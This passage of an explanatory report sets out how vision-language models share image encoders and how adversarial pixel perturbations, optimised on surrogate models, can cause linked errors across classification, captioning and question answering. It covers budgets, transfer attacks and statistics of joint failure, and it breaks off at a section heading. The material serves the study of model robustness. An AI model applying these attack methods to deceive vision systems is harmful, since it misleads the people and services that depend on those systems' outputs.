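# Shared image-text representations and linked errors in vision-language models

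## How one representation serves classification, captioning and question answering

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text and produces labels, captions or answers. Given a photograph of a brown dog asleep on a red sofa, it can pick the label "dog" from a list, write "a brown dog sleeping on a red sofa", and answer "red" when asked what color the sofa is. Engineers used to build a separate network for each task. Now they more often pass the image through one vision encoder, a network that turns the picture into vectors (ordered lists of numbers), and use those vectors for every task. Each task has a readout, which turns the vectors into that task's output. A readout can be as small as a comparison with a few class names or as large as a whole language model.

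If a small change to the photograph distorts the vectors, everything computed from them could go wrong together. In *XSPA*, a paper about an attack that alters only the pixels along two crossing lines, Hu, Han and colleagues (2026) claim that subtle changes to an image "may propagate through the common embedding space and induce correlated semantic failures across tasks". This assumes that classification, captioning and question answering pass through a common space. How far that is true depends on how the model is built, and there are three main designs.

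### CLIP: one vector for the picture, one for the text

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released with the paper *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), has two encoders. One takes an image and returns a vector, and the other takes a text and returns a vector of the same length. A vector that represents an image, part of an image or a text is called an embedding.

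Before training, the two kinds of embedding have nothing to do with each other. Training makes them comparable by contrast. The procedure takes a batch of N images with their captions and computes the similarity of every image to every caption, which gives a table of N × N numbers. Only the N entries on the diagonal belong to true pairs. The procedure then adjusts both encoders so that the true pairs score higher and the mismatched pairs lower. With four photographs and four captions, four entries should rise and twelve should fall. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular. For image i, with image vector $u_i$ and caption vectors $v_1, \dots, v_N$, the quantity to minimise is

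$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(u_i, v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(\cos(u_i, v_j)/\tau)}$$

where τ, the temperature, is a small positive number that magnifies differences between similarities. A second loss, with images and captions in exchanged roles, completes the objective. The outcome is a shared embedding space, in which the dog photograph lies closer to "a dog on a sofa" than to "a boat in a harbour".

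The loss rewards a caption for being closer to its image than the other captions in the batch are, but does not require the image and caption vectors to coincide. In practice, image vectors and text vectors settle in separate regions of the space, a separation known as the modality gap. So even in CLIP, the two kinds of vector are less mixed than the term "common space" suggests, but this doesn't harm classification, which depends only on rankings.

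Classification works without any further training, which is why the literature calls it zero-shot. The user lists the candidate classes and puts each into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." The text encoder turns each of these prompts into a vector, and the image goes to the class whose prompt has the most similar vector. In the notation of Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, slightly simplified, f is the image encoder, g the text encoder and $t_j$ the prompt for class j. The score of image x for that class is

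$$s_j(x) = \frac{\langle f(x), g(t_j) \rangle}{\lVert f(x) \rVert \, \lVert g(t_j) \rVert}$$

and dividing $\exp(s_j(x)/\tau)$ by the sum of the same expression over all classes gives a probability. Some invented numbers show how this behaves. Let the dog photograph score 0.27 for the dog prompt, 0.22 for a cat prompt and 0.18 for a boat prompt, with τ = 0.01. The model then assigns "dog" a probability of about 99 per cent. If some change to the image lowers the first score to 0.23 and raises the second to 0.25, "cat" wins with about 88 per cent. Shifts of a few hundredths in the cosine are enough to turn one confident label into another.

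CLIP can rank captions it is given, but it cannot write captions or answer open-ended questions.

### An encoder joined to a language model

Developers attach an image encoder to a language model to generate sentences. The language model accepts only vectors that represent words, so a module called a connector converts the encoder's output into vectors of the same size and kind.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, made about the simplest choice possible. Their model, LLaVA, takes the image encoder from CLIP and the language model Vicuna, and places a single matrix W between them. CLIP's encoder cuts the photograph into square patches and computes a vector for each. If $Z_v$ stands for these patch vectors, the language model receives

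$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

as though $H_v$ were a run of words in the user's message. Training has two stages. On 595,000 captioned images, only W changes, until the language model can produce the caption from the projected vectors. Then W and the language model change together, on 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about images. The encoder's weights stay frozen in both stages, so LLaVA processes a photograph with exactly the public CLIP weights.

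The successor, LLaVA-1.5, appears most often in work on attacks. It replaces the matrix with a small two-layer network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), and the earlier CLIP encoder with a version for larger images, 336 pixels square (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). The MLP alone raised accuracy on GQA, a question-answering benchmark, only from 46.8 to 47.3 per cent, so the linear map was already passing on most of what the language model could use. *Imp* (2024), which describes a family of small models derived from this design, reports that the language model receives 576 vectors per image, one for each cell of a 24 × 24 grid.

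Neither the encoder nor the connector receives the user's question. The same 576 vectors enter LLaVA-1.5's language model whether someone asks for a caption of the dog photograph or for the colour of the sofa, and only the language model processes the two requests differently. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of VLM designs, treats this arrangement of frozen encoder, shallow projector and conversational language model as the minimal template for such systems.

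*BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a more elaborate connector, a small transformer called the Q-Former, between a frozen encoder and a frozen language model. The Q-Former contains 32 query vectors learned in training. Through cross-attention, each query forms a weighted mixture of the encoder's patch vectors, and training determines what it gives weight to. For one of the encoders used, the output is 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The Q-Former reduces this to 32 vectors of 768 numbers, less than a tenth of the volume, and a linear layer passes them to the language model. Li and colleagues describe the result as an information bottleneck, whose training favours the visual information most relevant to text.

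Training BLIP-2's Q-Former also creates a second space, separate from CLIP's, in which images and texts can be compared. One of the three objectives in the first stage is a contrastive loss much like CLIP's, except that it compares a text with each of the 32 query outputs and keeps the highest similarity. The other two are generating the caption and judging whether an image and a text belong together. Text vectors from CLIP's text encoder can't be compared with the vectors in this second space.

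In LLaVA and BLIP-2, the visual vectors are the same for every task. *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead feeds the user's instruction into the Q-Former as well as the language model. The queries can then pick out different features for different requests, so a request for a caption and a question about the sofa yield different visual vectors from the same photograph. When Dai and colleagues stopped feeding the instruction to the Q-Former in one version of the model, accuracy on the image questions of ScienceQA, a benchmark of school science, fell from 70.4 to 63.4 per cent, and accuracy on GQA fell from 48.4 to 45.9 per cent. So the most useful features differ somewhat between requests, and two tasks that share an encoder may depend on different parts of its output.

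InstructBLIP also classifies images, but differently from CLIP. Dai and colleagues restrict the model's answers to a list of candidates and take the one to which the language model assigns the highest probability. "Classification" can thus mean comparing two vectors or selecting an answer with a language model, and the two methods do not necessarily fail together. Hu and colleagues measured classification on CLIP-style encoders and tested captions and answers on other models.

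### One sequence-to-sequence model for every task

A third design writes every task as a translation from one sequence into another. Florence-2, which Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Florence-2*, developed at Microsoft, has a vision encoder of a type named DaViT. Its output, after a linear projection, joins the embedded words of a task prompt in a single sequence:

$$X = [V', T_{\text{prompt}}]$$

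Here V′ holds the visual vectors and T the prompt. A transformer encodes the whole sequence, and a decoder generates the result as text. Positions in the image are also expressed as text. The vocabulary has extra tokens for 1,000 coordinate bins, so a box around the dog takes four tokens. All tasks share one set of weights and the standard next-token loss of language models. Xiao and colleagues trained the model on 5.4 billion annotations of 126 million images.

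The tasks have more in common in Florence-2 than in CLIP, which does not generate captions, or in a system that adds a separate classifier to an encoder. They share the encoder, the layers that mix image and prompt, and the decoder. But the prompt enters early enough to change the image features. *Florence-VL* (2024), which uses Florence-2 as the vision encoder of a larger model, compares the features that result from different prompts. A prompt for a detailed caption gives features that cover the general scene, one for text recognition gives features that centre on writing in the image, and one for locating objects brings out their spatial relations. These differences arise in the layers after DaViT, whose output is the same for all three prompts.

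*OFA* (2022) puts captioning, visual question answering, image-text matching and two object-locating tasks into one sequence format and trains a single model on them jointly. *Unified-IO 2* (2023) extends this approach to sound and physical action, and turns all inputs and outputs into tokens in what its abstract calls a "shared semantic space". Here the phrase means that the tokens share a format and a transformer. It does not imply that an image and its caption lie at a small angle to each other, as CLIP trains them to do.

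### What the tasks have in common

This report has so far used "shared" in three senses. Images and texts share a space when training makes their vectors comparable, as in CLIP. Several tasks share an encoder when they start from the same visual vectors, as captioning and question answering do in LLaVA. Several products share an encoder when different developers build on the same published weights.

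Several tasks can share an image encoder without a shared image-text space. A developer could train an encoder on images alone and attach a language model to it, and captions and answers would then both depend on that encoder. An image-text space can also serve a single task, as in a search engine built on CLIP. Hu and colleagues conflate these two kinds of sharing when they write that VLMs rely on a shared visual-textual space to support classification, captioning and question answering. A common encoder is enough for errors to spread between the tasks of one model. An image-text space also lets an attacker describe the desired error in words and compute how close the image has come to it.

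"Shared embedding space" is also an approximate description because tasks often use different vectors from the image encoder. CLIP compares a text with one pooled vector, which summarises the whole image after the encoder's last layer. Captioning and question answering usually start from the patch vectors, often from an earlier layer. On ScienceQA, LLaVA reached 90.92 per cent accuracy with features from before the last layer and 89.96 per cent with features from the last layer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the last layer may hold more global and abstract properties of the image, and the layer before it more local detail. This is a guess to explain a gap of about one point on one benchmark, but BLIP-2 also omits the last layer because results were slightly better without it.

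| Model | Visual vectors that the readout receives | Does the user's text change them? |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | One pooled vector | No |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 576 patch vectors | No |
| BLIP-2 | 32 query vectors | No |
| InstructBLIP | A fixed number of query vectors | Yes |
| Florence-2 | Visual tokens, mixed with the prompt | Not in the vision encoder, but in the layers after it |

CLIP's classifier and LLaVA's language model therefore share the encoder's early and middle layers and use different outputs, so their errors can be linked but don't have to be. A distortion that arises in the shared layers reaches both. One that mostly affects the last layer, or the step that forms the pooled vector, can make a zero-shot label wrong while barely changing the patch vectors. Conversely, a change to the patches that show the sofa might spoil the answer about its colour while the pooled vector still points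 towards "dog".

The third kind of sharing, between products, was easy to document for the models of 2023. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) note in *Exploiting Vision Encoder Vulnerabilities for Universal Adversarial Perturbations on Large Vision-Language Models* that LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5 take their encoder from CLIP, while InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, another early open model, take theirs from EVA-CLIP, a related but separately trained encoder. Dai and colleagues released InstructBLIP with four different language models, all using the same encoder. LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5, however, use different CLIP encoders for different image sizes, so "the same encoder" sometimes means only the same family.

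These cases may not represent open models released in 2025 or 2026. A developer may train a new encoder from scratch, or train a borrowed one further to suit the language model or to resist attacks. Either way, the encoder's vectors will not match those produced by the public CLIP weights. Anyone applying findings about CLIP to a recent model therefore needs to establish which encoder the model uses and whether its developer changed the weights. Even after such changes, the tasks within a single model still share one encoder, provided that they all start from it.

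### Perturbations, budgets and surrogates

A perturbation is any change to the input image. It may be ordinary, such as blur or compression, or adversarial, which means that someone has optimised it to cause errors. Kim and Um define the adversarial kind, for a classifier, as the solution of

$$\delta^{*} = \underset{\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \epsilon}{\arg\max} \; \mathcal{L}(x + \delta,\, y)$$

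where x is the image, y its correct label, δ the change and $\mathcal{L}$ a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse. The usual way to find δ is iterative: compute in which direction each pixel value should move to increase the loss, move it a little, cut back whatever exceeds the limit, and repeat.

The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Most often it caps how much any single pixel value can change (the case p = ∞), and authors write it as a fraction of 255 because digital images store each pixel's red, green and blue as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A budget of 16/255 lets each number move by at most 16 steps, or about 6 per cent of the full range. If a pixel on the sofa has the values 180, 40 and 45, then after the attack its red may lie anywhere from 164 to 196, its green from 24 to 56 and its blue from 29 to 61. On its own, the pixel looks like a slightly different red. But the budget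 does not limit how many values may change, so an attacker can adjust all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 image at once, each in the most harmful direction. Some attacks also restrict which pixels they change; Hu and colleagues confine theirs to about 1 per cent of them. Failure rates measured under different budgets are not directly comparable.

An attacker needs a model's weights to compute the harmful direction, but the operators of commercial systems keep those weights private. Attackers therefore commonly optimise the perturbation on a surrogate, a model whose weights are available, and then submit the altered image to the target model, hoping the error carries over. Hu and colleagues do this with a CLIP-style encoder as the surrogate. The meaning of a successful attack depends on how the surrogate is related to the target. If the target is LLaVA-1.5 and the surrogate is its own image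 encoder, the attacker already has the weights of the part that processes the image, and success shows that damage spreads from the encoder to the language model. Success against a target with an unrelated encoder is a stronger finding, because it shows that two separately trained encoders share a weakness.

Attacks differ, finally, in what they count as an error. An untargeted failure is any wrong output. For this case Hu and colleagues minimise a margin,

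$$z_y - \max_{k \ne y} z_k$$

the score of the correct class minus that of its strongest rival. Once the margin is negative, some other class has won, and it does not matter which. A targeted failure requires a particular wrong content chosen in advance, and there the attack maximises the probability of that class instead. Targeted success is harder to achieve, since turning the dog into anything else satisfies an untargeted attack, while a targeted one might have to turn it into a boat.

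The difference affects what "correlated semantic failures" could mean. If the altered photograph gets the label "boat", the caption "a small boat in a harbour" and the answer "a boat" when the model is asked what is on the sofa, the three outputs agree, and checking one against another will seem to confirm the error. Untargeted rates cannot reveal this agreement, because all three tasks may fail on every image in a test set even when their errors are unrelated. The dog photograph might get the label "cat", a caption about a beach and an answer that mentions a blue sofa.

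## What theory predicts about linked errors

### Displacement and margin

Let f be the vision encoder and z = f(x) the vector it computes for image x. A perturbation δ moves this vector by the displacement

$$d = f(x+\delta) - f(x)$$

Every task that starts from z now starts from z + d. Whether a task fails depends on how large d is and how much of it lies in directions that affect that task's readout.

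For small displacements, a readout behaves roughly like a linear function. The score that task k gives to the correct output then changes by $w_k \cdot d$, where $w_k$ is the direction in which that score rises fastest. The margin $m_k$ is the amount the score can lose before the output becomes wrong. Task k therefore fails when

$$w_k \cdot d < -m_k$$

For a CLIP-style classifier with two classes, the sensitive direction and the margin both have exact formulas. Salman, Shams and colleagues (2024) point out in *Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models* that such a model prefers prompt $t_0$ to prompt $t_1$ whenever $f(x) \cdot (g(t_0) - g(t_1))$ is positive, where $g$ is the text encoder. The sensitive direction is therefore the difference between the two text vectors, and the margin is the value of the dot product on the clean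 image. Captions and answers have no such formula, so $w_k$ is a local approximation to a whole language model. The score in that case might be the log-probability of "dog" minus that of the most likely competing word.

Suppose z has only two entries and three tasks each have a margin of 0.5, so a task fails if its score drops by more than 0.5. The class depends on the direction (1, 0), the caption on (0.8, 0.6), and the answer to a question about colour on (0, 1). The table gives the change in each score for four displacements of z.

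| Displacement | Class | Caption | Colour | Tasks that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.7, 0) | −0.70 | −0.56 | 0 | Class and caption |
| (−0.7, −0.7) | −0.70 | −0.98 | −0.70 | All three |
| (−0.4, −0.4) | −0.40 | −0.56 | −0.40 | Caption only |
| (−0.7, 0.7) | −0.70 | −0.14 | +0.70 | Class only |

The class and caption directions have a cosine of 0.8, so most displacements that damage one task also damage the other. But the directions are only partly aligned, so a displacement can still damage one task alone, as the last two do. The class and colour directions are perpendicular, so a displacement can damage either task without affecting the other.

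An attacker can change d only by changing pixels, so cannot choose it freely. For a small pixel change δ, d ≈ Jδ, where the Jacobian J records how strongly each entry of z responds to each pixel value. Salman and colleagues computed J for ImageBind, a model that builds on a CLIP-style encoder. It has 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns. In the examples they plot, the encoder amplifies image changes along a few directions far more than along the rest.

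This can link tasks whose readouts have nothing in common. Salman and colleagues derive how much one classification score varies when random noise of variance σ² hits every pixel. The same algebra gives the covariance of two scores, $w_1^{T} J J^{T} w_2 \, \sigma^2$. Suppose the encoder amplifies changes threefold along the diagonal (1, 1) and not at all along (1, −1), where its factor is 1. Then

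$$J J^{T} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the class and colour scores, whose directions are perpendicular, have a correlation of 4/5. An attack meets the same matrix. If someone changes the pixels in the direction that lowers the class score fastest (under a limit on the total squared change), the displacement is proportional to (−5, −4), and the colour score falls by 80 per cent as much as the class score. So the alignment that matters is alignment after the encoder has had its effect. Nobody can establish it from the readouts alone.

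These numbers are invented, and the linear picture holds only near the original image. Salman and colleagues found that the singular values, which measure the amplification, were quite different for an image and its adversarially altered version. Selected clean images kept their labels under noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, whereas most altered parachute images went back to "parachute" at 0.03. Directions computed on the clean image may therefore be a poor guide to where a long optimisation ends.

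### What the encoder discards, no readout can recover

The margin argument applies to readouts as they are. One might hope that a better language model would cope with the displaced vector. For some displacements it can't. If an encoder gives two images the same vector, a readout that receives only this vector and the same question has to produce the same output for both, or the same distribution of outputs if it samples. Suppose that the altered dog photograph gets exactly the vector of a boat photograph. A captioner that describes the boat correctly must then describe the dog as a boat, and so must any replacement for that captioner. In the terms of information theory, with Y the true content of the image,

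$$I(Y;\, \text{output}) \le I(Y;\, Z)$$

where I is mutual information and Z the encoder's output. Later processing can lose information about the image, but it cannot add any.

Encoders have to discard a lot of information. ImageBind turns 150,528 input values into 1,024 outputs, so there are at least 149,504 independent directions in which a small change to the pixels leaves its vector unchanged, to a first approximation. Much of the discarded information is noise or irrelevant detail that a good encoder should drop, but later stages can't recover any of it. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) make the same point about connectors in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, using the example of a picture in a single colour. Once a caption has reduced the picture to "green", nothing downstream can restore the exact shade.

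How close can an attacker bring two unrelated images? Salman and colleagues tried this on Imagenette, a set of 13,394 photographs from ten classes, of which ImageBind classified 99.38 per cent correctly. For each photograph $x_0$ and each of the nine other classes, they took the vector of a typical image of that class, $f(x_{tg})$, and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent to minimise

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f(x_0 + \Delta x) - f(x_{tg}) \rVert^2$$

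Salman and colleagues report success in all 120,546 cases, with changes too small to see. In a typical run, the altered image's cosine similarity to the target reached 0.98. ImageBind assigned every altered image to the wrong class. The researchers conclude that any downstream model built on the embedding will treat such an image as if it were the target.

That conclusion is right for an exact match and approximately right for a near one. Vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.98 still differ slightly, and a readout could in principle use that difference. A more serious restriction is that the bottleneck argument covers only tasks downstream of the match. ImageBind outputs one vector per image, like CLIP's pooled vector, and LLaVA's language model never receives such a vector. For the argument to cover captions and answers as well, an attacker has to match hundreds of patch vectors at once.

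A readout can also give the right answer when the encoder doesn't supply the information needed. If the encoder no longer conveys the colour of a stop sign, a language model will still answer "red", because stop signs are red. Gideoni and colleagues cite work in which VLMs miscount the legs of a three-legged chicken, seeming to rely more on general knowledge about chickens than on the picture. This reliance on general knowledge hides damage to the encoder whenever the usual answer is correct. If 70 per cent of the sofas in a test set were red, a model that always answered "red" would score 70 per cent without an image. A question-answering benchmark with predictable answers will therefore understate how much information the encoder has lost, and will make the answers seem less tied to the labels and captions than they are.

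### Why damage should spread more easily than a chosen error

In the earlier example with invented cosines, the dog prompt led the cat prompt by 0.05 and the boat prompt by 0.09. An error requires only that the 0.05 lead disappear, but the label "boat" requires the boat prompt to overcome the 0.09 lead and overtake the cat prompt too. With K classes, the chosen wrong class has to beat all K − 1 others, so the displacements that produce it are a subset, usually a small one, of those that produce any error.

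Each additional task adds its own conditions. For linked damage, the displacement must move every readout past its margin, in any direction. For a linked targeted failure, it must reach the "boat" regions of the classifier, the captioner and the answering model, and these regions may not overlap much. As a rough illustration, suppose three tasks fail on the same image, and each independently outputs one of ten equally likely wrong contents. All three would output the same wrong content in 1 case in 100, and all three would output "boat" in 1 case in 1,000.

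If the displacement lands close to the vectors of a real boat photograph, the readouts will agree more often than independent choice predicts, because they have learned to produce consistent outputs for boats. This suggests that an attack that reproduces the whole representation of another image should produce wrong outputs that are consistent with one another. A captioner's output is hard to predict when the attack only pushes one classifier's score below zero, since such an attack can stop as soon as the label flips, at a point that may not correspond to any natural image.

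### What joint failure rates would look like by chance

Let $p_k$ be the per-task failure rate, the share of images on which task k fails. It is best to count only images that all the tasks handled correctly before the perturbation, since otherwise old errors count as new ones. If the tasks fail independently, the joint failure rate of n tasks is the product

$$p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n$$

Correlated failure means a joint rate above this benchmark. For two tasks, the phi coefficient φ, which is the ordinary correlation applied to two yes-or-no outcomes, expresses the excess:

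$$p_{12} = p_1 p_2 + \varphi \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If captions fail on 50 per cent of the images and answers on 40 per cent, both will fail on about 20 per cent when the failures are independent. With φ = 0.5, the joint rate is about 32 per cent. The highest possible value of φ here is 0.82, not 1, because the tasks can't fail together on more than 40 per cent of the images. This makes it hard to compare values of φ from experiments with different failure rates.

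The per-task rates alone limit the joint rate:

$$\max\Big(0,\; \sum_{k=1}^{n} p_k - (n-1)\Big) \;\le\; p_{1 \dots n} \;\le\; \min_k p_k$$

If a strong attack causes failure rates of 90 per cent for labels, 85 for captions and 80 for answers, all three tasks must fail together on between 55 and 80 per cent of the images. Independence predicts 61 per cent. These rates alone guarantee that more than half of the images fail at every task, so that result would not be evidence of a common cause. A weaker attack is more informative. With rates of 30, 20 and 10 per cent, independence predicts a joint rate of 0.6 per cent and the maximum is 10 per cent, so an observed 8 per cent would be about thirteen times the rate expected under independence. If a paper reports only per-task rates, the joint rate could be anywhere between the minimum and maximum they allow.

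Checking three tasks in pairs can miss a link between their errors. For example, there might be four equally common kinds of image. No task fails on the first kind, and exactly two tasks fail on each of the others, a different pair each time. Each task then fails on half of the images and each pair fails together on a quarter, so φ is 0 for every pair. Yet the three tasks never all fail on the same image, whereas they would on 12.5 per cent of images if their errors were independent. The rate at which all three fail therefore has to be counted by running them on the same images.

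### Easy and hard images

Even a joint rate well above the benchmark does not prove that the tasks share a weakness. Some images are harder than others because the object is small, poorly lit, or partly hidden. Suppose that half of a test set is easy and half is hard, and that the two tasks fail independently within each half. If both tasks fail more often on the hard images, the joint rate across the whole set will still be higher than the benchmark.

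| Images | Caption fails | Answer fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Hard half | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| Whole set | 50% | 50% | 34% |

If errors were independent, the caption and the answer would both be wrong for 25 per cent of the whole set. The actual rate is 34 per cent, which corresponds to a correlation of φ = 0.36. For three such tasks, the joint error rate would be 26 per cent instead of 12.5 per cent. These figures would be the same even if the captions and the answers came from two unrelated models.

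In terms of margins, a hard image is one on which $m_k$ is small for every task, while a shared mechanism means that one displacement moves several scores. The two sources of correlation can be written separately. Let $F_k$ be 1 if task k fails and 0 otherwise, and let $q_k(x)$ be the probability that task k fails on image x when someone draws one of many possible perturbations at random. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(F_1, F_2) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(F_1, F_2 \mid x)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}_x\big(q_1(x),\, q_2(x)\big)$$

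The term on the right is the effect of difficulty, which is 0.09 in the example. The term before it measures whether, for a given image, the perturbations that spoil the caption also spoil the answer. It is zero in the example and should be positive if a common displacement causes the failures. To tell the two terms apart, an experiment needs many perturbations per image rather than one.

Another control is to attack the caption on one encoder and the answer on an unrelated encoder, each with its own perturbation. Any remaining correlation comes from the images. But adjusting for difficulty can overcorrect, because an image may have small margins for every task when the shared encoder represents it badly, which is also a shared weakness.

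### Do images and texts share enough of a space?

Evidence that images and texts do not fully share an embedding space challenges the claim that errors spread through a "common embedding space". The best-known evidence is the modality gap, a separation between CLIP's image vectors and text vectors. The gap exists before training because the outputs of each randomly initialised encoder fall in a different narrow cone, and the contrastive loss does little to remove it. Captions also contain much less information than images, which makes a close match difficult.

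The gap matters little for the spread of damage. If all text vectors share an offset c, it cancels in the classifier's sensitive direction, because (a + c) − (b + c) = a − b. A common offset of the image vectors cancels in d in the same way. Captioning and question answering in LLaVA don't require CLIP's text vectors. The gap matters more when an attacker wants to cause a specific error. Pulling an image towards the text vector for "boat" moves it towards a region that contains no photograph vectors, and a language model that has only received vectors of photographs may not describe the result as a boat. Salman and colleagues avoided this difficulty because their targets were vectors of real images.

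A deeper objection is that image and text representations differ in structure as well as position, so no shift or rotation could bring them together. Gideoni and colleagues begin with two results from linear algebra. If the cosines between concepts are the same in both representations, some distance-preserving linear map carries one onto the other. A linear map of any kind exists exactly when every linear relation in the source also holds in the target. For example, if zebra = horse + stripes for images, the same sum must hold for texts.

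They then argue that real models violate both conditions. In COCO, a dataset of captioned photographs, two street scenes have an image cosine of 0.96 but a caption cosine of 0.44, while two photographs of birds on branches have an image cosine of −0.06 but a caption cosine of 0.97. Across the dataset, the typical disagreement between an image model's cosines and a text model's is 3.3 times that between two text models. For CLIP's own image and text encoders, which were trained to align, the factor is 2.9. On 15,455 analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman", every text model placed the right concept in its top ten answers more than 75 per cent of the time, and every image model did so less than 45 per cent of the time.

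The cosine comparison evidently reflects something besides modality, probably the general level of a model's cosines. By the same measure, CLIP's image encoder differs from DINOv3, another image encoder, by a factor of 10.9, much more than DINOv3 differs from a text model. The theorem about linear relations is exact, whereas analogies in real models hold only approximately. If the vectors have more entries than there are concepts, some linear map will usually fit all the concepts, whether or not it works for new ones.

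A test on new concepts therefore gives better evidence. Gideoni and colleagues trained a version of LLaVA-1.5 on image-text data with certain concepts removed, such as pizza and umbrella. Its image encoder had learned only from labelled photographs, and the encoder and the language model could each handle the missing concepts on their own. The combined model named them in 21.5 per cent of test images, against 87.3 per cent after training on the full data. In a much smaller captioning model, the figures were 1.2 and 84.0 per cent. So the connector had, to some extent, learned a list of correspondences rather than a general translation from images to language.

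Misalignment between image and text vectors does not protect captions and answers from a displaced image vector, because both still depend on that vector. A connector that generalises badly should produce more errors on vectors unlike those in its training data, though the content of those errors will be less predictable. A displacement that moves an image vector closer to CLIP's text vector for "boat" may cause a language model with a separately trained connector to describe something else. Misalignment therefore weakens the prediction that linked errors will share the same wrong content, but the prediction that errors will occur together remains mostly intact.

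### Do several tasks protect a shared encoder?

Research on multitask learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once, has produced an argument in the opposite direction: more tasks should make the encoder harder to attack. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, define a model's vulnerability as the largest change in its loss that a perturbation within the budget can cause, averaged over images. For a small budget this is proportional to the length of the loss's gradient with respect to the pixels. With M tasks of equal weight, the joint gradient is the average of the task gradients $r_i$, and gradients that point in different directions partly cancel. On the assumption that all gradients have mean zero and the same distribution, vulnerability is proportional to

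$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + \frac{2}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j<i} \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_j)}{\mathrm{Cov}(r_i, r_i)}}{M}}$$

If every pair of tasks has the same correlation ρ, the factor simplifies to $\sqrt{(1 + (M-1)\rho)/M}$. It equals $1/\sqrt{M}$ when the tasks are independent (ρ = 0) and 1 when they are identical (ρ = 1), so identical tasks give no protection. For three tasks, it is 0.58 when ρ = 0 and 0.82 when ρ = 0.5.

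The result fits the geometry of margins. In the two-entry example, breaking the class alone takes a displacement of length 0.5. Breaking both the class and the colour answer takes (−0.5, −0.5), which is √2 times as long, or 0.71. The caption then fails without any further displacement, because its score drops by 0.7. Correlation between gradients makes failures occur together and also reduces the displacement needed to cause them together. Mao and colleagues' theorem therefore mainly explains when to expect linked errors, rather than counting against them. The theorem doesn't yield a joint failure rate, because it concerns the average loss, which can rise because one task collapses or because all of them get somewhat worse.

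Mao and colleagues also claim that training on a second task protects the first, even when the attacker targets only the first. They trained 110 two-task models on Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor scenes with tasks such as segmentation (assigning each pixel to an object class) and depth estimation. Under attacks with a budget of 4/255, 90 of the 110 models did better on the main task than a single-task model did. The average improvement across all 110 was 10 per cent.

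Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, repeated the work on a larger scale, with 935 models covering combinations of 11 tasks. The benefit of multitask training held when the attack budget limited the total squared change, the case covered by Mao and colleagues' theorem. It was not reliable when the budget capped the change to each pixel, as most attacks on VLMs do, or when the cap exceeded 4/255. The effect often reversed with larger encoders. When the attacker targeted one task, 80 per cent of the multitask models built on ResNet50 and ResNet152 were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts.

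They argue that the fragility of each task matters more than the number of tasks. They prove that, with equal weights, the increase in vulnerability from a new task has an upper bound that depends on the gradient of the new task and the largest gradient among the old ones, not on how many tasks there are. In their experiments, adding segmentation often caused most of the increase. For depth estimation with segmentation as the second task, changing the task weights in training cut the relative increase in error under a standard attack from 5.74 to 1.25. This apparent protection disappeared under a stronger attack that adapts its step size, where the relative increase was 17.17 without the new weights and 18.27 with them.

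Varying how much of the network the tasks share is the closest one can come to testing the mechanism directly. Neither study did this, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) did in *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks*. They compared models in which segmentation, depth estimation and surface-normal prediction (which way each surface faces) shared from none to all five of the backbone's layers. They attacked one task at a time and divided the average loss of performance on the other tasks by the loss on the attacked one. A ratio of 0 means that the other tasks lose no performance on average, and 1 means that they lose as much as the attacked task.

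| Attacked task | Ratio with no shared layers | Ratio with all layers shared |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Surface normals | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Depth | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Sharing increased the spread of damage in all three cases, as the displacement argument predicts. But even with a fully shared backbone, the other tasks lost at most about half as much as the target, and an attack on depth barely affected them. Zhang and colleagues also found that attacking the sum of the losses worked much like attacking segmentation alone, because segmentation had the largest gradients. To harm every task, they had to rebalance the gradients. The ratios come from six models and are based on average performance, not on counts of images where several tasks fail.

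All three studies used purely visual tasks, so it is uncertain whether their findings transfer to VLMs. Joint training can have a protective effect only if the tasks train the encoder, as they do in Florence-2 but not in LLaVA, whose encoder is frozen. The effect of shared layers doesn't depend on whether the tasks train the encoder. In LLaVA, captioning and question answering share the encoder, the connector and the language model, whereas CLIP's classifier shares only the encoder with them. If the trend that Zhang and colleagues found continues beyond the encoder, an attack on captions should harm answers more than it harms zero-shot labels.

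## Attacks whose damage is measured one task at a time

Most attack experiments on VLMs follow the same plan. The researchers compute a perturbation for each image on a surrogate, or with one task in mind, and save the altered images. They then run other models or tasks on these images and report each task's average score before and after. In the simplest case, the damage to task k over N images is

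$$D_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[s_k(x_i) - s_k(x_i+\delta_i)\big]$$

where $s_k$ is the score for one image. In classification this score is 1 or 0, so $D_k$ is the rise in the per-task failure rate. Captions usually get a graded score, which is harder to interpret. If the average falls from 80 to 40, every caption may have become half as good, or half of the captions may be worthless and the rest unchanged.

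### Two crossing lines of pixels

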